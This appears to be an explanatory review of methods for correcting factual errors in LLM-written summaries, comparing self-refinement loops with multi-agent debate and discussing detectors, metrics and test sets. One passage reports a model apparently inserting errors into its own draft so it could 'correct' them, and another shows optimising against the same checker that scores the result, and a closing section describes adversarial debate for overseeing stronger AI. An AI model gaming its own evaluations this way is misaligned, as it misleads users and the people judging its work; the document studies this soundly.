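# Multi-agent debate and single-model self-refinement for correcting factual errors in LLM summaries

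## What counts as a factual error in a summary?

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write summaries of news stories, council meetings and hospital records. Most of these summaries read well, but some contain statements that the original text doesn't support, such as a vote that never took place or a drug that the patient never received. Researchers call such statements hallucinations or factual inconsistencies, and have developed several ways to correct them after the summary is written. In self-refinement, one model writes a summary, gives feedback on it and then rewrites it. In debate, several models (or copies of one model) answer separately, read each other's answers, and then revise their own or choose among them. Comparing the two methods requires counting errors before and after correction, and researchers don't all count the same things as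 errors.

### Faithful to the source or true in the world

Take an invented example. The source document, meaning the text that a model has to summarise, consists of three sentences:

> The council discussed the bus-lane plan on 3 May. Councillor Ortiz thought it might cut delays by a tenth. The vote was put off until 17 May.

A model returns this summary:

> On 3 May the council approved the bus-lane plan, which will cut delays by a tenth.

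The summary has two errors. "Approved" contradicts the source, because the council had put off the vote and approved nothing on 3 May. "Will cut delays by a tenth" presents one councillor's guess as fact.

A summary is faithful if the source document supports every statement in it, whether or not those statements are true. Suppose the council does approve the plan on 17 May. The statement "the council approved the bus-lane plan" is then true, but it is still an error in a summary of this document, because nothing in the document supports it. Conversely, if the clerk wrote down the wrong date and the council really met on 4 May, a summary that gives the date as 3 May is faithful even though the date is wrong.

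In *TofuEval*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) gave annotators roughly this rule: a sentence is factually consistent if its content is stated in the document or can be inferred from it, and a summary is factually consistent only if all its sentences are.

The narrow definition is practical because anyone with the document can apply it without doing research, but it penalises helpful context. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, which compared human-written summaries with those of five recent models on five datasets. When checked against the source alone, the human summaries scored below the models' average on one dataset, a collection of science news where the instructions invited explanations of technical terms. Their scores recovered when the researchers checked the same claims against outside knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest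 that people tend to add outside material on purpose, as context, while models more often make it up.

Some correction systems use the wider standard. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, check each claim against Wikipedia and the open web as well as the source. Such a system might well leave "the council approved the plan" unchanged if it found a newspaper from 18 May. The success rates of such systems and source-only systems therefore measure different things.

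### The common types of error

Tang and colleagues sorted the unfaithful sentences in their collection by type. The examples below come from their annotated summaries of interviews and meetings.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | Experts dispute that weather is beyond the airlines' control; in the source they don't dispute it. |
| Added information | President Obama has called for procurement reform; the source contains no such call. |
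| Wrong reference | The current fleet is over budget; in the source it is the planned replacement fleet. |
| Opinion stated as fact | Airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves; in the source this is one speaker's view. |
| Wrong tense or modality | A judge has allowed students to graduate; in the source the ruling could allow it. |
| Faulty inference | Three carmakers will cut 300,000 jobs; the source's figures (30,000, 30,000 and 40,000) add up to 100,000. |

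Another category covers subtle shifts of meaning, such as saying a trial will "begin" when it will actually resume.

In the bus-lane summary, "approved" is a contradiction. The claim about delays fits two rows of the table, since it turns an opinion into a fact and a "might" into a "will". Overlaps like this make counts by type somewhat imprecise. The types still matter for correction, because they need different repairs (one can delete added information, but a wrong modality needs a different verb) and because some are easier to spot. When Tang and colleagues tested automatic checkers in 2023, all of them did fairly well on added information, perhaps because an unfamiliar name or event stands out. The language models among them missed far more errors of the other types than the smaller, specialised checkers did.

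### How researchers score faithfulness

Most measures are based on labels from people who read the document and the summary side by side and mark each sentence as supported or unsupported. These labels don't show how many errors a sentence contains. The bus-lane summary is a single sentence with two errors, so changing only "approved" to "discussed" earns no credit because the sentence is still unsupported.

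Labels for whole summaries are coarser still. By definition, one unfaithful sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators pass a summary when most of it is right. They had five language models score every sentence in four widely used collections, then compared the human verdict on each whole summary with its lowest sentence score (the strict rule) and with its average score. The average matched the human verdicts better for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two.

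This could have been the judges' fault, so the researchers also checked summaries that people had passed but that contained a sentence all five models had flagged as unfaithful. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had passed, depending on the collection. An annotator reread a sample and found that 61 of the 78 sentences flagged by all five models were unfaithful. When a correction method is tested on such labels, some of the errors it removes will therefore not have been labeled as errors.

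Human labelling is slow, so most studies of correction rely on a detector, which is a model or program that labels sentences automatically. MiniCheck is a small model that takes a document and one sentence and decides whether the document supports the sentence. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses MiniCheck because it performed about as well as GPT-4 at much lower cost. A summary's MiniCheck score measures the support that MiniCheck finds for its sentences. AlignScore, another specialised model, returns a number on a continuous scale, and researchers choose a cut-off using one part of the data, then apply it to the rest.

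Neither number shows which type of error is present or how much harm it would do. Neither accounts for missing information, so a summary that says only "The council discussed a plan" would pass any faithfulness check while leaving out nearly everything a reader wants to know. Some studies also use the same checker to guide the correction and grade the result, which tends to inflate the method's score.

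Researchers usually measure a detector by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported sentences it catches and the share of supported sentences it passes. If 10 of 100 sentences are unsupported, and a detector catches 6 of those 10 (60%) and passes 81 of the 90 supported ones (90%), its balanced accuracy is 75%. Researchers prefer this measure when errors are rare because a detector that passes everything would be right about 90 of the 100 sentences, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, the average of 0% and 100%.

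Balanced accuracy doesn't show how many of a detector's alarms are false, which matters a good deal for correction. The detector in this example raises 15 alarms, and 9 of them are false. Another detector could catch 9 of the 10 bad sentences and pass only 54 of the 90 good ones. Its balanced accuracy is also 75%, but it raises 45 alarms, 36 of them false. A model that rewrote every sentence this second detector flagged would mostly be rewriting good ones.

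Real detectors have often done worse than 75%. On summaries of the main topic of an interview, Tang and colleagues measured a sentence-level balanced accuracy of 69.2% for AlignScore and 64.9% for GPT-4. On the main topics of council meetings, GPT-4 did better, at 67.5% compared with 61.2% for AlignScore. Newer language models have replaced GPT-4, but AlignScore is a fixed program, so its weakness on such material affects any later study that uses it as a measure.

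Human labels don't reach 100% on this scale either. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had three crowd workers judge each sentence with the help of machine-written arguments for and against it. The resulting labels had a balanced accuracy of 92.8% against two experts' labels. Agreement among the workers was 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A gap of a point or two between correction methods may therefore be noise in the labels.

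The remaining common measure is a faithfulness grade from 1 to 5, which a strong language model assigns after reading the source and the summary, as a human rater would. Unlike a yes-or-no label, a grade can reflect how serious an error is. But it doesn't locate the error, and a 4 could mean one wrong digit or slightly loose wording throughout. Models also tend to favour their own text, so Liu and colleagues, who used all five of their models as judges, discarded each model's verdict on its own summaries.

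### The main test sets

TofuEval, by Tang and colleagues, has 100 dialogues of 800 to 1,200 words. Half are NPR and CNN interviews from the MediaSum dataset, and half are city council meetings from the MeetingBank dataset. Five models from 2023 summarised each dialogue on three topics. Professional linguists labelled all 3,966 sentences in the 1,479 summaries and wrote an explanation for each sentence they marked as factually wrong.

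Wadhwa and colleagues tested their correction method on 267 summaries from the MediaSum part of TofuEval and 272 of their own, which they made by running summarisation requests from UltraChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, through the small model Llama 2 7B. Of the TofuEval summaries, 56.6% were correct to begin with, so a method can do real damage there by changing good text. The UltraChat summaries are more than four times as long on average, and only 24.2% of them were correct to begin with.

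SummEdits contains artificial errors, made by changing a few words in correct summaries, so that a faithful and an unfaithful version differ by one small edit and read equally well. The documents come from several fields and average about 700 words. Such small edits cleanly test whether a model notices a detail, but they may not resemble the errors that models make unprompted.

FaithBench instead collects real errors made by ten models from eight families, labeled by human annotators, most of them specialists in the field. It uses summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the error rates of 40% to 50% quoted from it apply to hard cases rather than typical ones.

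The clinical set comes from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Models turn the account of a hospital stay into discharge instructions for the patient, and clinicians mark facts that contradict the record and unsupported details such as conditions, procedures, medications, times and numbers. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) used this set with clinicians who didn't know which model had written which text. For their main model, two clinicians marked each summary independently and then settled their disagreements.

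### How often current models get it wrong

The error rate depends on whether you count sentences or whole summaries. In TofuEval, GPT-3.5-Turbo made errors in 8.8% of its sentences about the main topics of interviews, but 22.2% of those summaries contained at least one error. Those rates are now out of date, but it is still true that with two or three sentences per summary, a modest rate per sentence becomes a large one per summary.

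For newer models, the broadest count comes from Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector and uses it to run a public ranking. In late 2025 it moved the ranking to a harder set of more than 7,700 articles, some of them very long. The detector flagged 13.6% of summaries by the newly released Gemini 3 Pro and more than 10% of those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Rates were higher for longer and more difficult articles. These rates come from one detector that judged whole summaries, without a human checking each one, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

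Clinical studies use human readers and arrive at figures that look much lower. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians label 12,999 sentences of model-written clinical notes in 2025 and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. The clinicians judged 44% of those serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. If errors fell independently, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would put at least one error into about 14% of ten-sentence notes, which is not so far from Vectara's numbers after all. (Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, so the true share would be lower.)

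Studies from 2026 tend to compare models by scores and totals. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, and human raters scored human-written summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for faithfulness and informativeness. That gap could come from a few bad errors or many slight ones. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) generated 1,800 summaries of clinical trials with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and unsupported claims were the most common failure for all three models.

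A larger model doesn't guarantee fewer factual errors either. In the discharge instructions that Seethakantha and colleagues studied, clinicians marked 36 hallucinations in GPT-5's summaries and 29 in those of Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, although they rated GPT-5's prose as clearly more fluent.

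## How does a model refine its own summary?

In self-refinement, a model works through a short cycle of prompts. The model doesn't change, so any improvement comes from the text it reads and writes during the cycle.

### The basic loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the cycle its best-known form. Call the model M, the source document x, and the successive versions of the text y₀, y₁ and so on. The loop then runs like this:

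1. M reads x and writes a draft, y₀.
2. M reads x and the current version, yₜ, and writes feedback on it, fₜ.
3. If the feedback reports nothing left to fix, or if t has reached a preset limit, the loop stops and returns yₜ.
4. Otherwise M reads x together with all the versions and feedback so far (y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ) and writes yₜ₊₁. The loop then goes back to step 2.

Step 4 includes the whole history so the model is less likely to repeat a mistake. The feedback prompt contains worked examples, which steer the model towards naming the faulty phrase and proposing a change. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds.

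Self-Refine tested a loop in which a model critiques and revises its own output. The seven tasks included writing dialogue replies, speeding up computer code and inventing acronyms, but not summarisation. The gains averaged about 20 percentage points, and some were much larger. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its first attempts in 74.6% of comparisons. But on maths problems GPT-4 only went from 92.9% correct to 93.1%. The models mostly failed to notice their errors, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to five points or more. Correcting facts in a summary is probably more like the maths than the dialogue, since a wrong detail in a fluent sentence can be as hard to spot as an error in a tidy calculation.

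Madaan and colleagues also read 35 of the loop's failures on the code and maths tasks. In 33% of them the feedback misidentified where the error was, and in 61% it proposed the wrong fix. In the remaining 6%, the feedback was good but the model carried it out badly.

Newer models show a similar gap between finding a fault and fixing it. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems in law, maths, the humanities and other fields (again, not summaries). When the prompt didn't say what was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over five turns. When the prompt listed the criteria that the last answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose by 79.7 points, to 98.4%.

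### One pass over the bus-lane summary

Take the unfaithful bus-lane summary as the draft:

> On 3 May the council approved the bus-lane plan, which will cut delays by a tenth.

Suppose that the model's feedback is right. It points out that the council put off the vote, so "approved" should be "discussed", and that "will cut delays" states one councillor's guess as a fact. The rewrite could be:

> On 3 May the council discussed the bus-lane plan, which one councillor thought might cut delays by a tenth.

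In the second round the feedback finds nothing to fix, and the loop stops with a faithful summary.

Now suppose that the feedback catches "approved" but misses the change from "might" to "will". The model carries out the feedback perfectly and writes:

> On 3 May the council discussed the bus-lane plan, which will cut delays by a tenth.

A second round gives the model another chance to correct the sentence. But because the same model is working from the same source document and much the same prompt, it may well miss the same word again, report no errors, and stop. The sentence would then be better than the original but still unfaithful to the source.

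### Loops built for summaries

The stopping rule matters more for summaries than for most of the tasks in *Self-Refine*, because many summaries are correct from the start and each unnecessary rewrite could introduce an error. The clinical system of Seethakantha and colleagues, for example, checks each new version with a hallucination detector and stops when the detector finds no more hallucinations or the system reaches its round limit.

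In *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model grades its own summary from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and explains each grade in a sentence or two. Any grade below 4 triggers a rewrite, up to three times. If no version passes, the system returns the one whose lowest grade is highest.

Nearly every draft already passed, so this loop rarely had anything to refine, and average grades across all the summaries rose by 0.5% at most. The headline gain of 33% in accuracy comes from the few drafts that didn't pass. For PubMed papers, for instance, the average accuracy of these drafts rose from 3.00 to 4.00. (Every average in that group is a multiple of one third, which suggests that it contained about three summaries.) Human evaluators compared drafts with refined versions for about 90 documents. They preferred the refined version for coverage 97% of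 the time but for accuracy only 62% of the time, so the loop seems to be better at adding missing information than at correcting errors.

A model can also draft, critique and rewrite a summary in response to one prompt instead of three. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?*, compared the two methods on 100 BBC articles, each with a specific request about what to summarise. GPT-4's refined summaries beat its first drafts in 77 of 100 cases with three prompts, and beat the same drafts in 53 with one prompt.

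A model may write a worse draft when the same prompt also asks it to critique and revise that draft. With GPT-3.5, critiques from this single prompt scored about twice as high for accuracy and completeness as those from separate prompts, yet the final summaries were worse. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model put errors into the draft so that it could correct them, which they call simulated refinement. However, GPT-4 judged the summaries on overall quality rather than faithfulness. It may also have favored longer summaries, since the three-prompt summaries averaged 174 words and the first drafts 113.

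### Detect, critique, refine

Wadhwa and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of loops for correcting factual errors. They tested four versions on the short interview summaries from TofuEval and the longer UltraChat summaries. In all four, the model is told to make as few changes as possible.

- Direct rewriting uses one prompt. If the summary has any factual inconsistencies, the model must fix them, and otherwise it must copy the summary out unchanged.
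- Feedback then rewriting is the closest to *Self-Refine*. The model goes through the summary sentence by sentence and either explains an error or answers "no error". A second prompt then asks for a rewrite based on this feedback.
- Detection then rewriting starts with MiniCheck. If it flags any sentence, the model rewrites the summary, but with no feedback about what is wrong.
- Detect, critique and refine combines the two. MiniCheck picks the sentences, and a model writes a critique of each one before the rewrite.

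In full, the last version takes a document D and a summary r and works as follows:

1. Split r into sentences s₁, …, sₙ.
2. For each sentence sᵢ, run the detector on sᵢ and D. It returns 1 if it finds an error and 0 if not.
3. If every result is 0, return r unchanged.
4. For each sentence with a 1, have the critic read D, r and sᵢ and write a critique fᵢ, which quotes the faulty words, explains why they are wrong and suggests a fix.
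5. Have the refiner read D, r and all the critiques together and write the corrected summary.

The refiner gets all the critiques at once so it can fit the changes into a coherent text. The procedure runs once, with no second check. In the bus-lane case, the detector would flag the summary's only sentence without giving a reason, and the critic would have to find both errors on its own. If the critic found only the error in "approved", the incorrect "will" would remain in the summary.

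The detector also changes the critic's task. Without a detector, the critic must decide whether the sentence contains an error. In the three-step version, the prompt says there is an error, and the critic must explain it. This helps if the critic tends to approve everything, but if the detector flags a correct sentence, the critic has to explain an error that doesn't exist. MiniCheck is wrong fairly often. On the interview summaries, it caught 64% of the unfaithful sentences, and only 54% of its flags were correct. Its balanced accuracy was 73.6%.

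### Where "self" stops being accurate

The original summary, the detection, the critique and the rewrite can each come from a different model. Wadhwa and colleagues used MiniCheck as the detector throughout. For the other two steps they used GPT-4, Llama 3 8B or Llama 2 7B. They also trained separate copies of the two small Llama models as critics and refiners, using critiques and rewrites by GPT-4 as examples. (A group of models could also take over a step and settle it by debate.)

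GPT-4 corrected only summaries written by other models, so its corrections were not self-refinement. The study's closest test of self-refinement was a small one with Llama 2 7B, which had written the UltraChat summaries and then critiqued and refined them without extra training. GPT-4 judged that 2% of the summaries improved and 32% got worse, even though MiniCheck had chosen the sentences to refine.

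A separate critic is useful partly because it can be trained for the job. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) rewarded critics according to how often a judge preferred the rewrites based on their critiques. On summarisation, models that rewrote their own text without a critic scored 77.6, on a scale where 50 means the rewrite is no better than the original. The score was 78.4 with an ordinary Llama 3 8B as critic, and 86.0 after that critic was trained. As in the study by Sun and colleagues, the judge assessed general quality, so these critics may have learned to improve style and coverage more than factual accuracy.

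### What each version gained

Wadhwa and colleagues had GPT-4 grade every summary for faithfulness from 1 to 5, before and after correction. The table gives the average change in grade, and the Llama columns give the results for the trained copies.

| Version | Interviews: GPT-4 | Interviews: Llama 3 8B | Interviews: Llama 2 7B | UltraChat: GPT-4 | UltraChat: Llama 3 8B | UltraChat: Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
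| Direct rewriting | +0.22 | +0.20 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Feedback, then rewriting | +0.49 | +0.04 | −0.04 | +0.28 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Detection, then rewriting | +0.47 | +0.19 | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.08 | +0.01 |
| Detect, critique, refine | +0.53 | +0.33 | +0.15 | +0.21 | +0.04 | −0.10 |

For GPT-4, direct rewriting is clearly the weakest version, and the other three are hard to tell apart. The differences between the three-step version and plain feedback are not statistically significant on either set. Scores were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference. The average for the interview summaries rose from 4.44 to 4.97 with the three steps and from 4.46 to 4.95 with plain feedback.

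For the small models, the results depend on the measure. On the interviews, the three steps with Llama 3 gave the largest rise in grade. When GPT-4 compared the old and new versions side by side, it rated 17% of the summaries better and 1% worse after the three steps, against 11% better after direct rewriting. On UltraChat, the three steps again led to the most summaries rated better for Llama 3 (14%, against 6% for direct rewriting), but the average grade rose by only 0.04. AlignScore, which runs from 0 to 1, rose most with the three steps for both small models on both sets, by 0.03 to 0.09.

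Part of the reason is that the other versions barely changed the text. With direct rewriting, Llama 3 left 83% of the interview summaries unchanged and Llama 2 left 95%. Both models had drifted towards copying, which is a safe answer for a model that has learned from a mix of correct and incorrect summaries.

GPT-4 graded all of this, including its own rewrites and those of models trained on its examples. Models tend to favour their own text, so the scores in the GPT-4 columns may be somewhat too high.

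### How good was the feedback?

Human annotators explained what is wrong in each unfaithful sentence of the interview summaries. Wadhwa and colleagues used these explanations to check whether a critic had found the same error as the annotator, with GPT-4 doing the matching.

| Critic | Sentences chosen by | Same error | Different error | No error reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No detector | 76% | 6% | 18% |
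| GPT-4 | MiniCheck | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | No detector | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | MiniCheck | 58% | 6% | 36% |
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | MiniCheck | 10% | 2% | 87% |

The trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 critics could explain errors reasonably well but couldn't decide whether a sentence had one. The Llama 3 critic answered "no error" to 99% of the errors that people had marked. Half of its training sentences had been correct, and it had learned to give that answer by default. The Llama 2 critic did the same. When MiniCheck chose the sentences and the critics were trained only on sentences with errors, both matched the human explanation 58% of the time.

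GPT-4, by contrast, found more of the errors without the detector. MiniCheck had marked 36% of the unfaithful sentences as faithful, so they never reached the critic. These account for nearly all of the 38% that GPT-4 missed in the three-step version. A detector helps only when it is better than the critic at spotting errors.

Without a detector, however, GPT-4 changed 92% of the interview summaries, although more than half were already correct. When MiniCheck checked the summaries first, GPT-4 left 51% unchanged. GPT-4 as judge found that only 1% of the summaries had become less faithful without the detector, so the extra edits did little factual harm. But it judged only faithfulness, so it would not have caught content lost in rewriting.

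More detailed critiques also led to larger improvements. Wadhwa and colleagues trained one Llama 3 critic only to quote the faulty words, and another to add the reason and a suggested fix. An ordinary Llama 3 then did the rewriting for both. On the interviews, the grade rose by 0.19 with the quotation alone and by 0.39 with the full critique. On UltraChat, it rose by 0.04 and 0.19. Training the rewriting model as well reduced the gains to 0.33 and 0.04. General-purpose critics from earlier studies did worse than the trained one, partly because they tended to point out missing details even when prompted to look for factual errors.

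Rewriting a summary is easier than producing a good critique of it. The researchers read 50 corrected interview summaries from each model and counted how many points of the feedback each model had applied. GPT-4 applied 92%, the trained Llama 3 96% and the trained Llama 2 69%. Madaan and colleagues likewise found that failures usually came from poor feedback, although a model as weak as Llama 2 can still fail at the rewrite.

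### When the detector also gives the score

Wadhwa and colleagues also report the change in the share of summaries in which MiniCheck flags no sentence. This measure shows by far the most impressive gains for the three-step version, between 19 and 24 percentage points for every model on both sets, but it is the weakest evidence in the study because MiniCheck also chose which sentences to correct.

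Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 unfaithful sentences. At its hit rates from the interviews, MiniCheck flags 64 of them and misses 36. It also flags about 55 faithful sentences, since only 54% of its flags are correct. If the refiner rewrites every flagged sentence until MiniCheck passes it, the MiniCheck score is perfect. But the 36 missed sentences are still unfaithful, and MiniCheck misses them again when it checks the result. The score also counts the 55 faithful sentences as repairs, although nothing was wrong with them.

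The UltraChat results suggest that this is a practical concern. With the trained Llama 2 models, the three-step version raised the share of summaries passing MiniCheck by 21 points, but GPT-4 rated only 7% of the same summaries as improved and 9% as worse, and its average grade fell by 0.10. With GPT-4 as critic and refiner, adding the critique step to detection raised the MiniCheck gain from 5.5 points to 22.8 but reduced the gain in GPT-4's grade from 0.27 to 0.21. (AlignScore moved in the same direction as MiniCheck both times, though by small amounts.) The researchers used the MiniCheck measure only to compare the two versions that contain MiniCheck, a comparison they considered fair. It may still favour the version with critiques, because they direct the edits to exactly the sentences that MiniCheck will check again.

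This problem is well known in machine translation. Choosing translations by a score favors those that are better, but also those that the score overrates. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) had a system produce 20 candidate translations of each sentence and used COMET, an automatic quality score, to choose among them. For translations from English into Chinese, the average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but a simpler score, which counts the character sequences shared with a human translation, fell from 43.2 to 39.8.

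Switching to another score afterwards doesn't necessarily solve this. Pombal and colleagues found that scores closely resembling the one used for choosing are inflated too. AlignScore and MiniCheck are both small models that judge whether one text supports another, so they may make some of the same mistakes, and their agreement on UltraChat is weaker evidence than it looks.

Newer loops for summaries still use the same judge to give feedback and to score the rewrite. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to turn the summary into questions and answers, then answer the same questions from the source document. For the bus-lane summary, one question might be what the council did with the plan on 3 May. The summary's answer is "approved it" and the document's is "discussed it", so the feedback includes the question and the document's answer. The same question-and-answer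 module then scores the rewrite. Among summaries that had first scored low for consistency, scores rose by 28% to 47%. Some of that rise would probably have occurred anyway, because a group picked for its low scores tends to score higher the second time.

On scientific papers from arXiv, however, the average consistency score across all summaries fell by 5.9%, from 0.778 to 0.732. The loop adds missing information first and corrects errors only once coverage is good enough, so it may have introduced new mistakes while adding content. The fall is stronger evidence than the gains because the scoring was biased in the loop's favour.

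## How does debate correct a summary?

A model that refines its own summary may miss the same error in every round. Debate adds agents, either copies of the model or different models, and one of them may notice an error the first missed. Researchers designed the basic method for questions with short answers, so it must be adapted for summaries.

### The basic protocol

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, gave an early version that many later studies build on. Take n agents and a task x (here, a source document and instructions to summarise it), and write aᵢ(k) for agent i's answer after round k. Debate then runs like this:

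1. Each agent reads x and answers alone, which gives a₁(0), …, aₙ(0).
2. In round k, each agent reads x and all the answers from round k − 1, then writes an updated answer, aᵢ(k).
3. If all the agents now agree, or if k has reached a preset limit, the debate stops. Otherwise the next round begins.

Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies of GPT-3.5 for two rounds of debate, without stopping early when the agents agreed. The table gives their results in percent. The reflection column reports results for a single agent that critiques and revises its own answer, much as in self-refinement.

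| Task | One answer | Reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School maths | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions | 63.9 | 57.7 | not tested | 71.1 |
| Biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | not tested | 73.8 |

Debate had the best score on every task, but the first three tasks used only 100 questions each, and its four-point lead over voting on school maths is within the margin of error. Du and colleagues left voting out of the last two rows because the answers were hard to compare. (That is true of biographies, but the exam questions were multiple choice, so a vote would have been possible.)

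None of these tasks is summarisation. The biographies come closest, since each is a list of facts about a computer scientist, but the agents wrote them from memory and ChatGPT checked them against facts from Wikipedia. The score therefore measures factual accuracy rather than faithfulness to a source. The agents also tended to drop facts they disagreed about. In a summary, this would remove some errors but could also remove correct facts that the agents might have confirmed by rereading the source.

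In some debates, the agents reached the right answer even though all of them began with a wrong one. Agents also sometimes settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it, perhaps partly through conformity, where an agent adopts an answer because its peers hold it.

### A round table of different models

In *ReConcile*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) use three different models as agents (ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2) instead of three copies of one. Each agent gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. Before each round, the system groups identical answers so that every agent sees the competing answers and the reasons for each. The prompt also includes a few human explanations that corrected the other agents' mistakes on earlier questions.

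The debate stops when all three agree or after three rounds. The team's answer is the answer a with the largest total weight:

W(a) = the sum of f(pᵢ) over all agents i that answered a

Here pᵢ is agent i's stated confidence, and f adjusts it because models often report high confidence even when they are wrong. Suppose two agents answer "yes" with adjusted weights of 0.3 each and the third answers "no" with 0.8. The team's answer is "no", although a simple majority would have chosen "yes".

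On 100 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, ReConcile scored 79.0%, compared with 71.3% for the best same-model debate. When Chen and colleagues replaced all three agents with ChatGPT but kept everything else, the score fell to 72.2%, a bigger drop than removing any other part of the system caused. They credit the variety of the models for ReConcile's higher score. But ChatGPT was the weakest of the three when answering alone (67.3%, against 73.7% for Claude 2), so some of the drop may come from using weaker agents.

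### Why summaries are harder

The agents on StrategyQA can only answer "yes" or "no", so a program can count votes and tell when they agree. Two summaries almost never match word for word. Suppose that three agents return these summaries of the bus-lane document:

- The council put off its vote on the bus-lane plan until 17 May.
- On 3 May the council discussed the bus-lane plan, which might cut delays by a tenth, according to one councillor.
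- On 3 May the council discussed the bus-lane plan, which will cut delays by a tenth.

The first two answers are both faithful, though they share little wording. The last two are worded similarly, but the last is unfaithful because it presents a guess as a fact. A program that grouped answers by wording would wrongly put the last two together.

In *MAMM-REFINE*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted the ReConcile protocol to the detect, critique and refine steps of Wadhwa and colleagues. They used two agents, either two copies of one model or one copy each of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and allowed up to ten rounds. The agents debated a yes-or-no label for each sentence or chose among finished texts, which avoided the problem of matching texts. They also tested a version in which the agents instead kept rewriting.

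### Debating a label

In label debate, the agents decide whether the source document supports a given sentence. The original unfaithful summary, for example, says, "On 3 May the council approved the bus-lane plan, which will cut delays by a tenth." The first agent might answer "no" because the council had put off the vote, and the second might answer "yes" because the date, the plan and the figure of a tenth all appear in the source.

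In round 1, each agent reads the other's answer and reasoning. The second agent checks the line about the vote, finds that the first agent is right and changes its answer to "no". The agents now agree, so the debate stops and the sentence moves on to correction.

The label is right, but neither agent has mentioned the change from "might" to "will". A critic that relied only on their reasons would report only half the problem. If both agents had answered "yes" at the start, the debate would have ended immediately and the summary would not have changed.

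### Selection and free rewriting

In selection, the agents choose the best of several finished candidates. The candidates can be whole summaries or critiques, and each agent can contribute one. Suppose that the bus-lane rewrites are:

1. On 3 May the council discussed the bus-lane plan, which will cut delays by a tenth.
2. On 3 May the council discussed the bus-lane plan, which one councillor thought might cut delays by a tenth.

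Each agent returns the number of the candidate it chose and its reasons. If one picks candidate 1 because it is shorter and the other picks candidate 2 because the source uses "might", they read each other's reasons and choose again. Agreement is easy to check, and the agents only debate when their choices differ, which saves model calls. But they can only select from the existing candidates, so if every candidate contained "will" instead of "might", they couldn't correct it.

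Free rewriting, unlike selection, lets agents combine their corrections. If one agent corrects only "approved" and another corrects only "will", each can read the other's version and write one that includes both corrections. But an agent can also copy a mistake from its peer, or introduce a new one while rewording a sentence that was already correct. Wan and colleagues found selection more reliable than free rewriting.

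Free rewriting also leaves each agent with its own text at the end. Wan and colleagues averaged the scores across these texts, but a reader needs a single summary. One solution is an aggregator, an agent that reads all the texts and writes the final summary. It can combine the best parts of several texts, but because it writes after the debate ends, no other agent checks its work for mistakes unless the system adds another step.

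Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, had agents debate feedback on a text rather than the text itself. One debater looks for errors using a list of error types, and the other does so without the list. They read each other's feedback, add what they missed and remove mistakes. A third agent, the judge, decides whether the two sets of feedback agree, and a fourth rewrites the text using both.

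The texts in this test explained why a political claim was true or false. This task resembles summarisation because every statement must follow from the evidence supplied. Human annotators found 17 errors in 20 explanations after debate, 32 after self-refinement and 25 with a single prompt. But only six of the 20 explanations were fully faithful after debate, compared with four for each of the other methods, and the sample is too small to show much about how often debate produces a fully faithful text.

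### Arguing before a judge

In the debates described so far, the agents cooperate to find the best answer. Adversarial debate is meant to help a person or a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a game in which two agents state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

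Cooperative debate works only if the agents make different mistakes and can recognise a good correction. The adversarial game depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, an agent that lies will usually lose, so the best strategy is to tell the truth. The judge needs to examine only the line of argument that the two agents chose to dispute, rather than every possible argument.

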